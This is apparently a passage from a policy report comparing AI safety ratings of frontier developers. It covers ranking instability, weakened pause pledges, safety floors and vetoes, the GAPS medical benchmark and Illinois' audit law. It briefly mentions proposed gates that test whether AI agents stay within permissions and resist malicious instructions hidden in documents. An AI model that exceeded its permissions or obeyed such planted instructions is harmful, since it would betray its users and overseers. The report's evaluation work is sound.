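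Even the three groups may partly reflect how well the vendors presented. Eight of the nine qualities had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, although qualities such as good memory and support for common technical standards have little to do with each other. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which an impressive demonstration raises every score. If so, the groups remained when the weights changed because all the scores measured much the same impression.

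A regulator can also use a rough ranking to decide which developer to inspect first, because if it picks the wrong one, it loses some time but can inspect another later. But inspectors care most about the lowest-ranked developers, and that is where FLI's ranking was least stable. Half of the pairs among its bottom five companies changed order between two editions. A regulator could treat those five as one group and choose among them by how capable their models are and how many people use them, since a careless developer with a weak model may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one with a powerful model.

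### Releasing, licensing and stopping

The risk management benchmark that Stelling and colleagues use describes how a release decision should work:

1. The developer states its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it is willing to accept.
2. It chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and a measurable standard for its safeguards.
3. If the model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguards have to meet their standard.
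4. If they can't, the developer pauses development or deployment until they can.

These steps don't depend on other developers' results. Anthropic, first in the Future of Life Institute's index, faced two decisions of this type in 2026, and the concerns behind them would remain even if its rivals were less careful. According to the institute, Anthropic's Mythos system could find and exploit unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system, and was among the systems that companies considered too consequential to release without strong restrictions. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security.

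The most common objection to safety rankings is that a company can rank first without being safe. FLI's top-ranked company in summer 2026 had a C+ overall, and no company did better than a D+ on existential safety, where panel members called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Defenders can reply that rankings are only meant to compare companies, and that customers have to buy from someone. That reply is fair as long as buying from nobody isn't an option and the grade appears beside the rank. The grade needs to be there because a company can advertise being "ranked first for safety" much more easily than it can advertise a C+.

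The levels that a release decision needs have barely been defined. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study score below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and they typically use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would meet them. FLI's grades don't provide these levels either, because nobody knows what probability of harm corresponds to a C+. A licensing authority could use such grades as evidence, but it would still have to write its own standard.

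### When the whole industry gets worse

If every company lost ten points, the ranking would stay the same. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues list how much several companies lost. Adding the losses back to the 2025 scores gives the 2024 scores for four of them:

| Company | 2024 score (rank among the four) | 2025 score (rank among the four) |
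| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 60 (1) | 31 (4) |
| Anthropic | 51 (2) | 46 (1) |
| OpenAI | 49 (3) | 35 (3) |
| Google | 47 (4) | 41 (2) |

All four scores fell, but Anthropic rose to first place and Google rose from last to second. Someone who saw only the ranks would think both had become more transparent.

The scores aren't on a fixed scale either, because the index changed its indicators and companies in 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were new and scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 46, so they account for about five of the 17 points lost. The published averages don't show how much of the rest is a real decline.

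The clearest case of companies retreating together on safety is the weakening of their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to stop unilaterally if their models approach a danger limit. These are the top four companies in its ranking, so none of them lost a place to another for doing so.

FLI's grades hardly reflected the retreat. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01 points between the two editions, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, presumably because reviewers liked other parts of the new policy. Absolute grades can therefore also miss a collective decline if they average a broken promise with improvements elsewhere.

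A list of specific commitments, checked in every edition, would be a better record, because readers could see a commitment become vaguer without needing a score. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The older version set a threshold at AI substantially speeding up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The newer one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to check.

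### What a company gains from a higher rank

A company can move up a ranking because it improves or because its rivals get worse. It can also lower its standards without losing its place. In FLI's summer edition, Google DeepMind is 0.69 grade points ahead of Meta, so it could drop by about two grade steps and still be third.

Some safety frameworks contain a similar comparison with competitors. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind judges danger relative to models already "widely available", and that Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The version of Anthropic's policy they assessed let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one developer lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

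Suppose three developers start with equal risk, and each promises never to create more than 5% more risk than the riskiest of the others. If they take turns raising their risk to this limit, then after 15 turns the riskiest developer will create about twice the original risk, even though all three have kept their promises.

Stelling and colleagues also report the opposite argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a developer that sticks to fixed thresholds could lose out to competitors with weaker safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause but, according to the Future of Life Institute, only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Rating organisations can't arrange such a coordinated pause, whether they publish ranks or grades.

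A company gains nothing by exceeding a fixed standard, but in a close ranking it always has a reason to do more. Comparing companies also makes it harder for them to claim that a precaution is impractical. For instance, SaferAI gave G42 90% for its management committee on AI risk and gave ten of the other eleven companies zero, so those ten can't easily argue that no AI company could set one up.

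The evidence on how companies respond to rankings is thin. The transparency index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This is a guess from a single pattern of scores, but if it's right, a ranking mainly puts pressure on companies near the bottom.

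### Safety floors and vetoes

An overall score can hide a critical failure. If FLI's panel had given Anthropic an F for existential safety instead of a D+, the company's overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.4. Anthropic would still have received a C+ and ranked first.

A *safety floor* prevents this by setting a minimum that an item must meet whatever its other scores. A *veto* is a rule that lets one finding, or one evaluator, exclude an item. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a veto in *GAPS*, a benchmark of 92 questions about lung cancer for AI systems that give medical advice. An answer earns credit for each useful element and loses some for each error:

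score = (credit earned − penalties) / credit available

The benchmark limits this to between 0 and 1. If an answer contains a critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, it scores zero, however good the rest is.

In tests of five models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no critical errors. Claude Opus 4 made 3.3% of the critical errors the rubric lists for the simplest questions and 25% of those for the hardest. The 25% figure is uncertain because the hardest level has only seven questions, with about 16 listed errors in total.

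The veto applies to individual questions, so a model that gives dangerous answers can still have a high average over all 92. Suppose model A scores 0.8 on 90 questions and makes a critical error on the other two, while model B scores 0.7 on every question. A has the higher average, 0.78 to 0.70, even though only A gave advice that could kill someone. A hospital would want a second minimum standard that applies to the model as a whole.

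Such a floor needs very accurate judges. In *GAPS*, three AI models vote on each element of the rubric, and their verdicts matched those of senior clinicians 90% of the time. The rubric lists about 209 critical errors. If the judges had even a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, a model that made no critical errors would have an 88% chance of being flagged at least once. A doctor should therefore confirm any flagged error before it disqualifies a model.

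When there are several evaluators, someone also has to decide how many must fail a company before it is excluded. Suppose three independent evaluators each fail 10% of safe companies and pass 30% of dangerous ones. If any one of them can veto a company, they exclude 27% of safe companies and let through 3% of dangerous ones. If exclusion takes a majority, they exclude 3% of safe companies and let through 22% of dangerous ones. A single veto makes more sense where a missed danger would be catastrophic. It protects less than in this example when all the evaluators read the same company reports, because they will tend to miss the same things.

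The height of the floor matters even more. Here is what three possible floors would do to the nine companies in FLI's summer edition:

| Minimum grade in all six domains | Companies that meet it |
| --- | --- |
| D- (no F) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| D+ | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| C- | None |

Whoever sets the floor should do so before seeing the grades, because otherwise they could choose a floor that decides which company wins. A floor can also settle a dispute about values without anyone having to argue the case. For example, Mistral has an F in five domains and fails all three of these floors, but it objects to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) whole approach to open models. Floors are easier to defend when they test something evaluators can check and few people dispute, such as whether the company has published a full safety framework. FLI tells Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek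 and Mistral to publish one, so those four would fail.

Ali and colleagues propose floors for the bank's next comparison. They call them gates, and each platform would have to pass all of them before anyone looked at its score. The gates would test, for instance, whether an agent stays within its permissions, keeps a complete record of its actions and resists malicious instructions hidden in documents. The bank would then choose

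best platform = the one with the highest Σ_d w_d × x_d among those that pass every gate

where x_d is the platform's score on quality d and w_d is the weight of that quality for the bank's purpose. Nobody has tried this yet. The original comparison included no tests with malicious inputs, so the top-scoring platform might have failed.

### Laws that require independent audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier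 AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty and some others don't begin until 1 January 2028.

A decision to permit or penalise depends on whether a developer reaches a required level, and a compliance audit checks this against the law's requirements. The developers partly determine how demanding that level is, because the law requires each of them to write and publish its own framework for catastrophic risks, and an auditor who checks a developer against a vague framework will find few violations. Anthropic's policy already provided for outside reviews about once a year, but a developer could pass such a review with procedures that don't work because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, the policy limited reviews to whether the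 company had followed its procedures.

The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, but no procedure for reconciling auditors who reach different conclusions.

Such a procedure would matter for comparing developers. If every developer hires a different auditor, no two auditors assess the same developer, so nobody could tell whether a good rating reflects a careful developer or a lenient auditor. Developers would also have a reason to look for a lenient one. The state could fix this by having a second auditor repeat some of the audits, or by asking all auditors to assess the same fictional developer.

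It would help if the auditors at least worked from similar rules, but the law firms disagree somewhat about how similar the state laws are. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three states' laws harmonised enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

### Confidential grades

Because FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, outsiders can't check how far the reviewers agree. Confidentiality is reasonable, because reviewers who work in AI research may depend on the companies for data, funding or their students' jobs, and may grade more honestly if the companies can't see their individual grades.

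FLI could publish more without naming reviewers. For each pair of companies, it could report how many reviewers graded the first higher, how many graded the second higher and how many graded them equally. To do this safely, it would have to pool the six domains. If only three reviewers graded a domain and all three preferred the same company, anyone who knew who they were would know how each had judged the pair. FLI could also give the grades to an outside statistician, who would publish only measures of agreement.

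SaferAI shows that much more openness is possible, since it publishes the reasoning behind every score, though its scorers are staff rather than invited academics. By contrast, the bank in the study by Ali and colleagues didn't keep its panel members' individual scores, so nobody can calculate how far they agreed.

### A procedure for reporting combined ratings

An organisation that wants to publish a combined ranking could go through these steps in order:

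1. Publish each evaluator's scores, with what it assessed, the date of its evidence, and any material it shares with other evaluators or ties it has to the companies.
2. Apply safety floors chosen in advance, and list the companies that fail, with the reason.
3. Treat nearly equal scores from the same evaluator as ties.
4. Report the unanimous order, the pairs that every evaluator places the same way round.
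5. Give the votes on the other pairs, and only then a combined ranking with some measure of its uncertainty.

The minimum standards come before the ranking because under some rules, such as the Borda count, a company that fails them could otherwise affect the order of the companies that pass.

As an example, take a customer choosing among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It uses FLI's summer 2026 grades along with the older SaferAI and FMTI scores, and excludes any company with an F in one of FLI's domains. Meta and xAI both have an F for existential safety, so three candidates remain. The customer treats scores as tied if they are within 0.3 grade points at FLI, two percentage points at SaferAI or three points at the FMTI. (These windows are only for illustration. Each evaluator should set its own from how much its scorers disagree.)

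| Pair | FLI | SaferAI | FMTI | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | 3–0 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic | Tie | Anthropic | 2–0 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Tie | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | 1–1 |

The unanimous order contains only one pair, Anthropic above Google DeepMind. The combined ranking puts Anthropic first, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind joint second. Without the tolerance windows, OpenAI would have beaten Google DeepMind 2–1, and FLI's vote would have depended on a difference of 0.27 grade points.

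If FLI published standard errors, the report could include an interval for each rank. For now, the customer can test the ranking by leaving out one evaluator at a time. Anthropic stays first in every case. Google DeepMind is second if SaferAI is left out, OpenAI is second if the FMTI is left out, and the two remain tied if FLI is left out. The customer therefore has some grounds for preferring Anthropic, but should choose between the other two on price or fit.

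A stricter customer might require at least a C- in every domain. All five companies would then fail at the second step, and the report would end there without a ranking.
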